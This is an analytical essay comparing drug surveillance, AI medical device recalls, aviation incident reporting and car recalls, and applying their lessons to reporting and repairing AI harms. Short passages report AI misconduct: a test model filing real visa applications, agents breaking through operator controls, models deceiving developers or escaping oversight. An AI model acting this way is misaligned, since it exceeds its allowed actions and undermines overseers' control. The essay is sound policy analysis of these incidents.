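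All of these researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. Somebody watching in 2000 would have had to check every new drug against every common illness. Testing 1,000 drugs against 100 illnesses at the usual 5% level of significance would produce about 5,000 false alarms. The methods also have weaknesses. Patadia and colleagues did not correct for the fact that people on rofecoxib may have been sicker to begin with. Comparing patients with their own past can exaggerate the risk of a new drug, because more people will be taking it in later months whether or not it harms the heart.

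Better detection might not have been enough, either. Merck and the FDA had the VIGOR results more than four years before the withdrawal but lacked agreement about what they meant. Health records could have helped with this, since they allow a comparison with people who took neither drug, but someone would still have had to accept the findings.

### Most reactions go unreported

Rofecoxib was an extreme case of a general problem. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. The median share that went unreported was 94% across all the studies and 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

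Later studies found much the same, though reporting rates vary widely. Alatawi and Hansen estimated that people reported between 0.01% and 44% of reactions to statins, depending on the reaction. Even severe injuries can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of the 674 cases reached the national monitoring programme. Reporting also varies by place, and the FDA found that American counties with low reporting rates had more children, more rural residents and more people with limited English.

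A legal duty to report doesn't ensure that harm gets reported. Swiss health professionals must report serious drug reactions, yet earlier studies found that they reported only 3% to 12% of the hospital admissions that drugs had caused. In *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction-related hospitalizations*, Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026) looked for these cases by searching the diagnostic codes that hospitals already record. Four hospitals that had been sending in about 18 reports a year produced 200 from at most six months of admissions. Checking a patient's file took a median of one minute, and writing up a confirmed case took eight. The search improves reporting and takes little work, but it finds only cases in which a doctor has already blamed a drug, so it would have missed nearly all the rofecoxib heart attacks.

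The British government told Parliament that under-reporting need not stop a monitoring system from finding new hazards (Hansard, 2004). It cited an estimate that family doctors report 30% to 50% of serious reactions not yet on the drug's label, which are the ones regulators most need to hear about.

The government is probably right about rare and distinctive injuries. If a regulator needs five reports to act and doctors report 40% of cases, about 12 people are harmed first. If doctors report only 6%, the number is about 83, which is still small for a widely used drug. With a common illness such as heart attacks, five reports can't show that the drug is causing harm. The regulator needs enough cases to show an excess over the normal number, and doctors have little reason to report any of them. If the normal rate were known exactly, an 18% increase would reach two standard deviations after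 about 145 heart attacks where 123 were expected. Complete records can therefore, in principle, reveal even a common harm early, after only 22 extra heart attacks.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices that use AI are subject to the same kind of surveillance, and their record is now long enough to study. Most are programs that help doctors read scans. Nearly all reach the American market through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to test it prospectively on patients. Very few of the cleared devices have been tested on patient outcomes (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

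*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) a total of 182 times. The most common reason, a wrong diagnosis or measurement, accounted for 109 of the recalls. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

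Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as manufacturer type and medical specialty. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in the raw numbers for 903 devices, where manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After they adjusted for other device features, however, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect, which makes the link less certain. Whether the product included hardware was a much stronger predictor of recall. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of software-only devices, so many of the recalls may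 have had little to do with AI.

The median time to a recall in this study was 458 days, far less than the 4.2 years for drugs. Part of the difference may be real, since anyone who measures a tumour again can catch a program that measured it wrongly. But many AI devices are new, and a device that has been on sale for two years can't yet have had a recall in its fifth. A recall is also often a smaller step than a boxed warning. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls, so the number of faults companies fixed that way is unknown.

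Ren and colleagues looked for problem reports in the FDA's device database and for safety notices in 18 European countries, and found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Either the manufacturers learned of the faults in other ways or the reports were too badly labelled to match to the devices.

When reports do exist, they can be hard to interpret. Tuoi Tre News carried a Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, about a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI to the device, and at least 100 afterwards. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the reports are unconfirmed, and the totals don't show how many operations used the device in each period.

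### What a chatbot provider could see

Many of the harms people fear from chatbots are more like rofecoxib's heart attacks than like a patient's skin peeling away. People who don't use chatbots also become depressed, lose their savings and ignore worrying symptoms. If a model makes these outcomes slightly more common, no single case will reveal the increase, and the family will usually have no reason to suspect the product. Collections of AI incidents that rely on news stories will miss nearly all of these cases, though they will catch more of the bizarre failures, which people recognise at once.

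Unlike drug regulators, a chatbot's provider can log every conversation and knows which version of the model each person used. It can also give a new version to a randomly chosen half of its users. Random assignment removes the main weakness of the rofecoxib studies, because the two groups will be alike on average in age, health and everything else except the model.

Even so, a small effect on a rare misfortune is hard to detect. Suppose a serious misfortune happens to 10 in 100,000 people a year, a chatbot has 500 million users, and a new version raises the risk by 2%. If everyone gets the new version, it will cause 1,000 extra cases a year. If only half of them get it, and the provider somehow learns of every case in both halves, the difference will still take about ten months to reach two standard deviations. Signs of trouble in the conversations are much more common. If one user in 1,000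 shows signs of acute distress each week, a 2% rise would produce a difference of seven standard deviations after one week.

So logs could cut a detection delay from years to days, but only for what appears in them. Distress in a conversation is a proxy for harm, and medicine has had mixed experience with proxies. Accelerated approval of drugs usually relies on them, such as tumour size instead of survival, and Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved this way had about twice the rate of later safety events. Logs also end when the conversation does, so a provider can't distinguish a user who died from one who got bored without linking its logs to health records, which would seriously intrude on privacy. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs at all when the model runs on other people's computers.

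The people with the best data may also have reasons not to look for harm, or not to tell anyone what they find. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system like those for drugs, with compulsory reports for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary ones for the rest, because a broader duty could swamp the system with poor reports. This would help with harms that somebody recognises, but it would add little for a harm like rofecoxib's, since nobody who saw a single case would know there was anything to report. Requiring large providers to compare model versions for signs of harm, and to show the results to someone outside the company, would help more.

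## Incident reports: aviation's record and AI's

Commercial aviation provides the best case for learning from incidents, partly because a plane crash can't go unnoticed the way the rofecoxib heart attacks did. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, but only one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Flying became about 39 times safer in half a century. Better engines, radar and flight simulators account for much of this, but engineers and regulators often chose what to improve next based on investigators' findings.

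### How aviation learns from accidents and close calls

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had descended too early because they misunderstood their instructions. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told the other airlines.

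Two years later the United States opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it can guarantee reporters anonymity and offer them some legal protection, so pilots have little to fear from reporting a mistake.

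A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can't punish anyone or issue rules, and it lets outside experts and the companies involved take part. According to Wei and Heim, this makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because they want to see the evidence. Their review of incident reporting in nine industries found that systems rarely both produce safety lessons and hold people responsible, because people who expect a fine are less likely to report. Aviation avoids this problem by giving the two jobs to different agencies.

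The board can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order them. Its airworthiness directives require owners to inspect a type of aircraft, alter it or stop flying it, and flying a plane that doesn't comply is illegal. The FAA knows who owns each plane, and mechanics must record the work they do. Compliance can therefore get close to 100%.

### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how repair can fail even with all of this in place. Boeing had installed software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

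On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew regain control, and they landed safely. The crew's written report left out some of the most important symptoms, and the airline put the plane back into service. The next morning, with a different crew, it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. No national reporting system could have helped in less than a day, but a fuller report to the mechanics might have.

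The crash made the failure evident immediately. Investigators recovered the flight data within days, and tracing the problem took about a week. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued a temporary remedy, an emergency directive that told pilots how to recognise the problem and to respond by cutting power to the motor that moves part of the tail. Boeing began preparing a software fix.

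In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody corrected the fault. It assumed that about one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. The FAA decided that the planes could keep flying until the software was ready, relying on the directive in the meantime. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the analysis a year later.

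A rough calculation shows why waiting could look reasonable. The estimate of 15 crashes covered a future fleet of about 4,800 planes. If each flew for 30 years, that would mean about one crash per 10,000 plane-years of service. With around 300 planes in service, the chance of another crash in the next five months would be only about 1%.

On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people. Following the directive, its crew had cut power to the motor, but the plane was going too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after most other regulators had already done so, and didn't let it fly again until November 2020.

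The estimate was probably much too low, though the FAA may just have been very unlucky. One crash in the plane's first 17 months of service was already a far higher rate than the estimate implied. Boeing's original safety assessment had assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly, and the analysis behind the estimate still assumed that 99% of crews would. People who estimate the danger of a newly discovered fault can easily reuse the assumptions that caused it to be missed.

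The temporary remedy was also weak because it relied on users to work around the fault. A company that tells people to double-check its chatbot's medical advice while engineers retrain the model does the same, usually with people who have much less training than pilots. The stronger remedy, grounding, was available all along and needed no new software. The closest equivalents for a hosted model are rolling it back or withdrawing it.

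### Building a database from the news

AI has no equivalent of the safety board, and no widely used system collects near misses (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). It does have several public databases, which researchers and volunteers have built mostly from news stories.

The AI Incident Database takes its inspiration from aviation. Anyone can submit a published report, usually a news article. Editors review the submissions and group those about the same event into one incident. An incident can be any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and a plausible argument that harm occurred is enough. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor follows news media around the world in near real time and records hazards as well as incidents.

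Popchanovska and colleagues drew 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. Both sources cover the whole world, so most of the difference must come from how they search for incidents and what they count as one. Neither number is a good measure of how often AI causes harm.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database and found that the collection depends heavily on a few people. Most submitters have sent in a single report, while a handful, including past and present editors, have sent in hundreds. One of the most active submitters described giving up on an incident when new articles stopped being interesting or time ran out. Nearly all the reports are in English, and surprising or controversial events are overrepresented, as in any collection of news.

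News stories also rarely explain why a system failed. Richards and colleagues describe one exception, the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Official accident investigators published detailed reports on it, and a later study used these and other accounts to identify 24 separate sources of risk, including organisational ones. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.

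### What happened after the incidents

In 2023 the database's editors began tagging official responses from the organisations responsible for an incident, hoping these would contain the technical detail that news stories lack. Richards and colleagues found responses to only 5.8% of new incidents since the tagging began. In total, 48 incidents had at least one response.

Even this overstates how often anyone answered. Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that 97% didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. Many described what victims, parents or politicians had done. Others quoted companies that journalists had contacted, and the companies often blamed somebody else. For example, when a sepsis prediction program made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could adapt it to their own practice.

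Only five reports were proper official responses. One was a blog post by Microsoft about its chatbot Tay, and another was a report from a company whose security robot had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. All of the organisations said they meant to learn from what had happened, but none explained what they had learned or would do differently.

Knowing who was responsible didn't make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the incidents with a response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system, most of which involved deepfakes, made up 9% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a response. Other people responded in these cases. After fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, the database recorded 21 responses, including from parents,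 the school, the police and politicians.

In their larger collection, Popchanovska and colleagues got a very different result, identifying a response in 71% of the entries. They counted actions by courts, regulators and customers as well as companies, and also counted promises. In an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, for instance, one of the actions they counted was a statement that thousands of people would be working around the clock to flag content.

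Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to pick out these actions and checked a sample of 375 against the articles. About 87% were faithful to the source. What the articles leave out is therefore a bigger problem than misreading them. They warn that much of the response to an AI failure happens inside the company, where engineers retrain the model, change the monitoring or fix the software around it. Companies seldom publish records of this work. Lawsuits, fines and public statements are much easier for journalists to find, so they are probably overrepresented.

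Repairs are even harder to see because each entry is based on only one article, the first linked to it. That article will often have appeared before anyone had time to repair anything, so a fix that came a month later would be missing.

### Why these figures aren't repair rates

The 5.8% figure measures published responses, so it doesn't show that companies leave about 94% of faults unrepaired. If one company quietly repaired 90 of its 100 faults and another repaired none of its 100, but each published statements about six, the database would show the same response rate for both.

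Calculating a repair rate also requires a list of faults, but the databases list events. The AI Incident Database contained 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, with the company as both developer and deployer, and these might have had anywhere from one cause to 41. It also contained 44 scams, nearly all involving deepfakes, and many of these have no known developer who could repair the model. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures of the same kind should count as one incident or many. The choice could change a repair rate several times over, even if companies did the same repair work.

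Finally, someone would have to measure the harm again after a fix. This is fairly easy in aviation, because regulators know roughly how many flights take place and hear about nearly every crash. With AI, people outside the company usually cannot tell how many people used a faulty version or how often it failed before and after a change.

The companies themselves know much more. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people reported 38.3% of them and automated monitors caught the rest. Such records can show how failures are discovered, and records that tracked each fault until it was repaired could also be used to calculate a repair rate. Outsiders would need the companies' cooperation or a law that gives them access.

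### What companies must report in December 2026

Lawmakers have started to require some reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The state could lock in poor rules by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious harm by acting too late, so it requires companies to disclose evidence that can guide later decisions.

The table compares the main duties. Sidhu and colleagues describe the triggers and most of the deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) covers the European code of practice, and METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* gives the deadline and start date for New York's RAISE Act.

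| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 August 2026 in the original Act (see below) |
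| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | The underlying duty began on 2 August 2025; signing the code is voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
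| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73's reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. When reporting will start in practice is uncertain, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product. The code of practice matters more for chatbots, because it applies to the models behind them.

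The American triggers are narrow. Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that made depression slightly more common among millions of users would probably not qualify, however many people it harmed in total. New York originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, before its legislature adopted California's definition. The main exception is the trigger for deception, which applies before anyone has been harmed.

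The EU's broader definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. But someone still has to connect the harm to the AI system, and a reporting system can miss many cases at that step. Doctors, for example, fail to report most drug reactions.

A short deadline also doesn't speed up detection. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. An AI model's false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected until late September, so even a one-hour deadline would have left most of that delay. Deadlines help most when a company knows about a problem and would rather wait to report it, or when other companies could be about to make the same mistake.

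The reports may also contain little about repairs. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a report under SB 53 must give the nature and date of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. Reports under the European code should include more, such as the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective action. The code's regular updates and final report come closer to tracking a fault until it is repaired.

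California's reports are exempt from its public records law, though officials can share them with lawmakers and other agencies. The state is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027. Secrecy protects trade secrets and may encourage companies to be frank, but it also keeps useful details from other developers. The aviation system removes names from its reports and puts many of the reports in a public database, so other airlines can learn from a close call.

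### Near misses and the fear of lawsuits

The US government has recently moved closer to the aviation approach. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the government's response to an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model the company was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. None of the applications went further. The White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a process for disclosure.

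Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train and test advanced AI agents. They cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks through its operator's controls, even if no outsider is harmed, as well as near misses. Under the practices, companies should preserve the evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. This last step is the most useful for repair because it stops a company from running the faulty system while it works on a fix, whereas airlines kept flying the 737 MAX while Boeing worked on one.

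Hoefer sees a conflict between making the reports useful and making them safe to write. A frank report includes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Aviation addressed this by sending confidential reports to an agency that couldn't punish anyone. If AI companies are asked to report directly to officials who may act against them, they have a reason to report as few events as possible and to describe them vaguely.

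However, promising a company that nobody will use its reports against it could weaken the deterrent effect of liability. A reasonable compromise would protect reports of near misses but leave companies fully liable for actual harm. A developer would then risk far less by reporting a close call than by ignoring it.

### Requiring approval before release

Some members of Congress want the government to act before a model can cause an incident. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

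Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest in requiring permission, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards but would let the government stop a dangerous model.

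These proposals wouldn't replace incident reporting. None of the current proposals would override stronger state laws, though an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace the FRONTIER Act*. Incidents are also part of the argument for approval. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups cited cases of models escaping human oversight as evidence that models need more examination before deployment.

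Aviation uses both methods, since a new type of airliner needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers. The FAA approved the 737 MAX, but it had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and some of the officials involved didn't know how powerful MCAS had become during development. The reliability of an approval therefore depends on how well the reviewers know what they are approving. Unlike the SAFE AI Act, the other two bills would rely on independent organisations to check the models instead of having the government test them itself.

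Approval can also miss faults that only appear in wide use. The power to halt a model after release would help with some of these. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to order a halt, although most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. The FAA had a similar power when the first 737 MAX crashed, but did not ground the plane until 135 days later.

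## Car recalls: how many products get the repair

It is illegal to fly an airliner that doesn't comply with a safety directive, but an American car owner can usually ignore a recall letter indefinitely. Car recalls therefore show how many cars get a free repair when owners are left to arrange it. Regulators have tracked repair rates across hundreds of millions of vehicles.

### From a defect report to a repaired car

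A recall starts when a carmaker or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not meet a federal safety standard. The carmaker files a report that identifies the vehicles, describes the problem and sets out its plan for a free repair. Within 60 days it must write to the owners by first-class mail. If it has no repair by then, it sends an interim warning and writes again when the repair is ready. Owners then take their cars to a dealer. The carmaker reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter for two years and then once a year for three more.

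NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the agency's formula:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

Vehicles that inspection shows don't need the repair also count as remedied. Suppose a carmaker recalls 100,000 cars, 5,000 of them have been scrapped, and dealers repair 57,000. The completion rate is 57,000 ÷ 95,000, or 60%. If the carmaker also deducts 10,000 cars because it couldn't reach their owners, the rate rises to 67% with no additional repairs, even though many of those cars may still be on the road. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) notes that inconsistent state rules on scrapping cause some cars to be wrongly labelled as unreachable.

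### What NHTSA found in 3,297 recalls

The 2025 study covers 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks from 2010 to 2022, involving 336 million vehicles. NHTSA took each recall's completion rate from the fifth quarterly report after the remedy became available, so that recalls with longer records wouldn't look better. By then, dealers had repaired 61% of the vehicles recalled by the major manufacturers. The rate was lowest for recalls that began in 2015 (52%) and highest for those that began in 2022 (69%).

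These figures can replace the invented completion rates in the earlier example of a product that causes 10 harms a day. If a remedy that is 90% effective reaches 61% of the copies, 4.5 harms a day remain. After about four and a half months, the harms since the repair outnumber the 600 that came before it.

By the fifth quarter, about 80% of recalled cars had been repaired when carmakers had a remedy ready within 60 days, but only about 50% when the remedy took a year. The share still unrepaired was about two and a half times as high with the slower remedy, and every car stayed dangerous during the wait. NHTSA suggests that owners may become frustrated or lose interest when they find that no repair is available. But recalls with late remedies may also involve older cars or more difficult repairs, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

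The age of the cars matters too. The study groups the recalls from 2018 to 2022 by the age of the oldest vehicle in each:

| Age of oldest vehicle | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 34.2% |
| 10 years or more | 62.6% |

According to the study's text, completion falls as vehicles get older, but in this table it falls and then rises. The last two rows have probably been swapped. A more detailed table in the study gives rates between 55.8% and 72.8% for 2018 recalls whose oldest vehicles came from model years 2009 to 2014, and so were about four to nine years old. The average of those rates can't be 40.4%, the grouped figure for that age range in 2018, but it could easily be 65.7%, the figure for the oldest group. With the two rows switched, completion falls with age from 84% to 63% to 34%.

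A steady fall also makes more sense. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing under warranty, and the dealer knows who bought them. Older cars change hands, and their owners tend to use independent garages.

NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 measures recalls at the eighth quarterly report instead of the fifth, and it gives no overall average. The individual rates vary widely. Ford's recall of 1.28 million cars for faulty brake hoses reached 39.2%, while Tesla's recall of 1.10 million cars for faulty power windows reached 99.3%, because Tesla could send the repair remotely. NHTSA warns against using the list to rank companies, since the age of the cars and the supply of parts differ so much. In the 2025 study, Mercedes-Benz's completion rate rose from 24.5% for its 2019 recalls to 90.3% for its 2020 recalls. The rise probably had more to do with what the company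 was recalling than with its effort.

### Takata's exploding airbags

The largest recall in American history covers about 67 million airbags in the United States with inflators made by the Japanese company Takata, which supplied 19 carmakers. After years of heat and humidity, the propellant in an inflator can break down and burn too quickly. The inflator then explodes and fires metal fragments at the people in the car, which can kill them even in a minor crash. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States.

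The repairs began very slowly. In November 2014, Honda and Toyota each said they had repaired less than 6% of their recalled cars (Insurance Journal, 2014). NHTSA was demanding that carmakers extend their regional recalls to the whole country. Takata replied that this could lead to deaths by worsening the shortage of replacement parts. The company had an obvious interest in a smaller recall, but the shortage was real, and replacing inflators in cool, dry Montana would have left fewer for Florida.

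NHTSA eventually sorted the cars into 12 priority groups, with older cars in hot and humid places generally first. Its deadlines for having enough parts ran from March 2016 to September 2020. Some owners received a new inflator of the same faulty type as a stopgap. A new inflator is less likely to explode than an old one, but the car would need a second repair later.

By December 2016, carmakers had replaced 12.5 million Takata air bag inflators, about 18% of the number they would eventually have to recall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Automakers need to expedite Takata air bag recalls affecting 42 million cars* (2016). Krisher, writing for the Associated Press in November 2017, put the share at 43%.

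The Takata airbag defect was deadly, but old cars and scarce parts still held down the repair rate. In NHTSA's 2025 study, every major manufacturer with Takata recalls except Land Rover had a lower completion rate for them than for its other recalls. Mercedes-Benz's rate was 12.2% for Takata recalls and 70.2% for its others. Many owners also misunderstood the danger. In interviews, some thought that the airbag might only fail to inflate, or that a seatbelt would keep them safe.

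Repeated attempts to reach owners didn't always work either. Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022) describes a fatal crash in Kentucky involving a 2002 Honda Accord. The owner bought the car in 2008, and Honda recalled it in 2011. Honda said it tried to reach the owner more than 300 times, but the car never got the repair.

### What coordinated outreach achieved

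Under a 2015 settlement with Takata, an independent monitor, John Buretta, oversaw the recalls. At first, most carmakers relied on occasional letters, written in technical English and sent to vehicle registration addresses. They later added phone calls, emails, home visits, other languages and blunter warnings. In *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, Buretta (2020) reported a completion rate of 79% across the first ten priority groups. He would have expected the campaigns to level off at about 60% without the extra outreach. Eighteen months after launch, the Takata recalls had completion rates 2.2 to 3 times those of other recalls of cars of similar age.

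Buretta was judging a programme he had helped to run, and publicity about the deaths must also have encouraged repairs. But the results for some of the most dangerous vehicles are hard to dismiss. According to NHTSA, the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under a do-not-drive warning rose from 6% to 82% in ten months of 2018, and the rate for high-risk 2001 to 2003 Hondas reached 96%.

Finding the owners was a large part of the work. Once more than 60% of the cars in a campaign had been repaired, the registration data were wrong for about half of the rest. Letters carrying the logo of a state's motor vehicle department roughly tripled the number of repairs, apparently because people trusted them more than letters from a carmaker. In Houston, 85% of the owners who spoke to canvassers at home booked a repair. In two similar trials for one manufacturer, the completion rate was 11 percentage points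 higher in the trial where a mechanic could come to the owner.

Some of the improvements Buretta reports are smaller than they sound. One company's postcards got a 540% better response when they came from local dealers, but even then no more than about 3% of recipients responded. The high completion rates came from many such efforts over several years.

Australia stopped people from registering cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and reached a completion rate of 99.9%. NHTSA is wary of copying this because it would most burden people with lower incomes, who are more likely to own old cars and to have no other way of getting to work. The objection is fair, but these people are also the most exposed to unrepaired airbags. Free repairs at home would reduce the conflict between the two concerns.

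CarPro's *Takata Airbag Updates and Recall Guide* (2025), citing NHTSA data, says that 69% of the airbags recalled in the United States have been repaired. Buretta's 2020 figure of 79% may be higher only because it left out the last two priority groups and probably treated scrapped and missing cars differently.

### When the maker doesn't know the owner

Carmakers can use registration records to find owners, but the makers of toys, lamps and hair dryers often don't know who bought their products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees recalls of such goods, analysed 865 closed cases from the mid-2010s. According to an official quoted in CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), companies had corrected about 65% of the products. That figure includes stock in warehouses and shops, which is easy to find. Among products already in consumers' hands, the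 rate was about 6%.

The rate was around 50% when a company could contact all or nearly all of its customers directly, compared with 6% when it relied on a press release. Consumer response was also higher for expensive products, at about 32% for those that cost $10,000 or more and about 4% for those that cost less than $20. Recalls of personal emergency alarms had some of the best results. The makers had their customers' contact details, and the customers had a strong reason to want a working alarm.

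The 6% figure makes the remaining danger look larger than it is, because many people throw cheap products away. *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of a fast-food toy. A parent who throws the toy away after hearing about the recall has removed the hazard, but the CPSC counts the toy as uncorrected. At the workshop, the lawyer Charles Samuels argued that the agency should count only products still in use. That would be a better measure, but much harder to calculate.

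A representative of the retailer Target proposed a simpler test, which was whether any more incidents follow a recall. Nancy Cowles, of the advocacy group Kids in Danger, replied that a child may die five or ten years after a recall, and that some recalls begin before any incident has occurred. So when a harm is rare, a year without incidents after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

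### What a completion rate leaves out

NHTSA can't verify the repair counts that carmakers send it, or the numbers of cars they report as scrapped or stolen. It also doesn't grade recalls by severity. It has tried to identify the serious ones by searching descriptions for words such as "crash", but this can also pick up a recall for a misprinted tyre-pressure label. An overall completion rate could therefore look respectable even if carmakers repaired 90% of the cars recalled for labels but only 50% of those recalled for brakes.

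Within one recall, the unrepaired cars may be the most dangerous. Suppose that 80% of the recalled cars are fairly new, and dealers repair 90% of them. The other 20% are old and ten times as dangerous, and dealers repair only 40% of them. The completion rate is 80%, but the repairs prevent only 54% of the harm, even if they all work. In the Takata recalls, NHTSA tried to avoid this by sending parts to the riskiest cars first.

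Completion rates also don't measure whether the repair works. For example, a car with a stopgap Takata inflator could count as repaired even though that inflator would itself have to be replaced. Until early 2019, Ford's figures may have included some cars twice, once for the stopgap and once for the final repair. Measuring how well a repair works would require comparing failure rates in repaired and unrepaired cars, which NHTSA's completion studies don't do.

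### Which of these problems AI shares

Most of the reasons recalled cars go unrepaired don't apply to a hosted model, because the provider can change it for everyone at once. A late fix still prolongs the harm, but the delay doesn't make users less likely to receive the fix.

Businesses that build products on a hosted model are a partial exception. They often stay with one version because a new one might behave differently and break their product. If the provider puts the repair only in a newer version, these customers have to act, as car owners do, and some will put it off. But the provider can set a date for switching off the old version, a power closer to Australia's registration ban than to anything an American carmaker has.

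Open-weight models have the same problem as car recalls, but worse, because their developers are more like toymakers who don't know who their customers are. The 6% response rate for product recalls announced by press release may therefore be a better starting guess than the 61% rate for cars for the share of copies that get fixed. That guess could be too low, since people who run their own models probably follow news about them more closely than toy buyers do. Many old copies may also sit unused and harm nobody.

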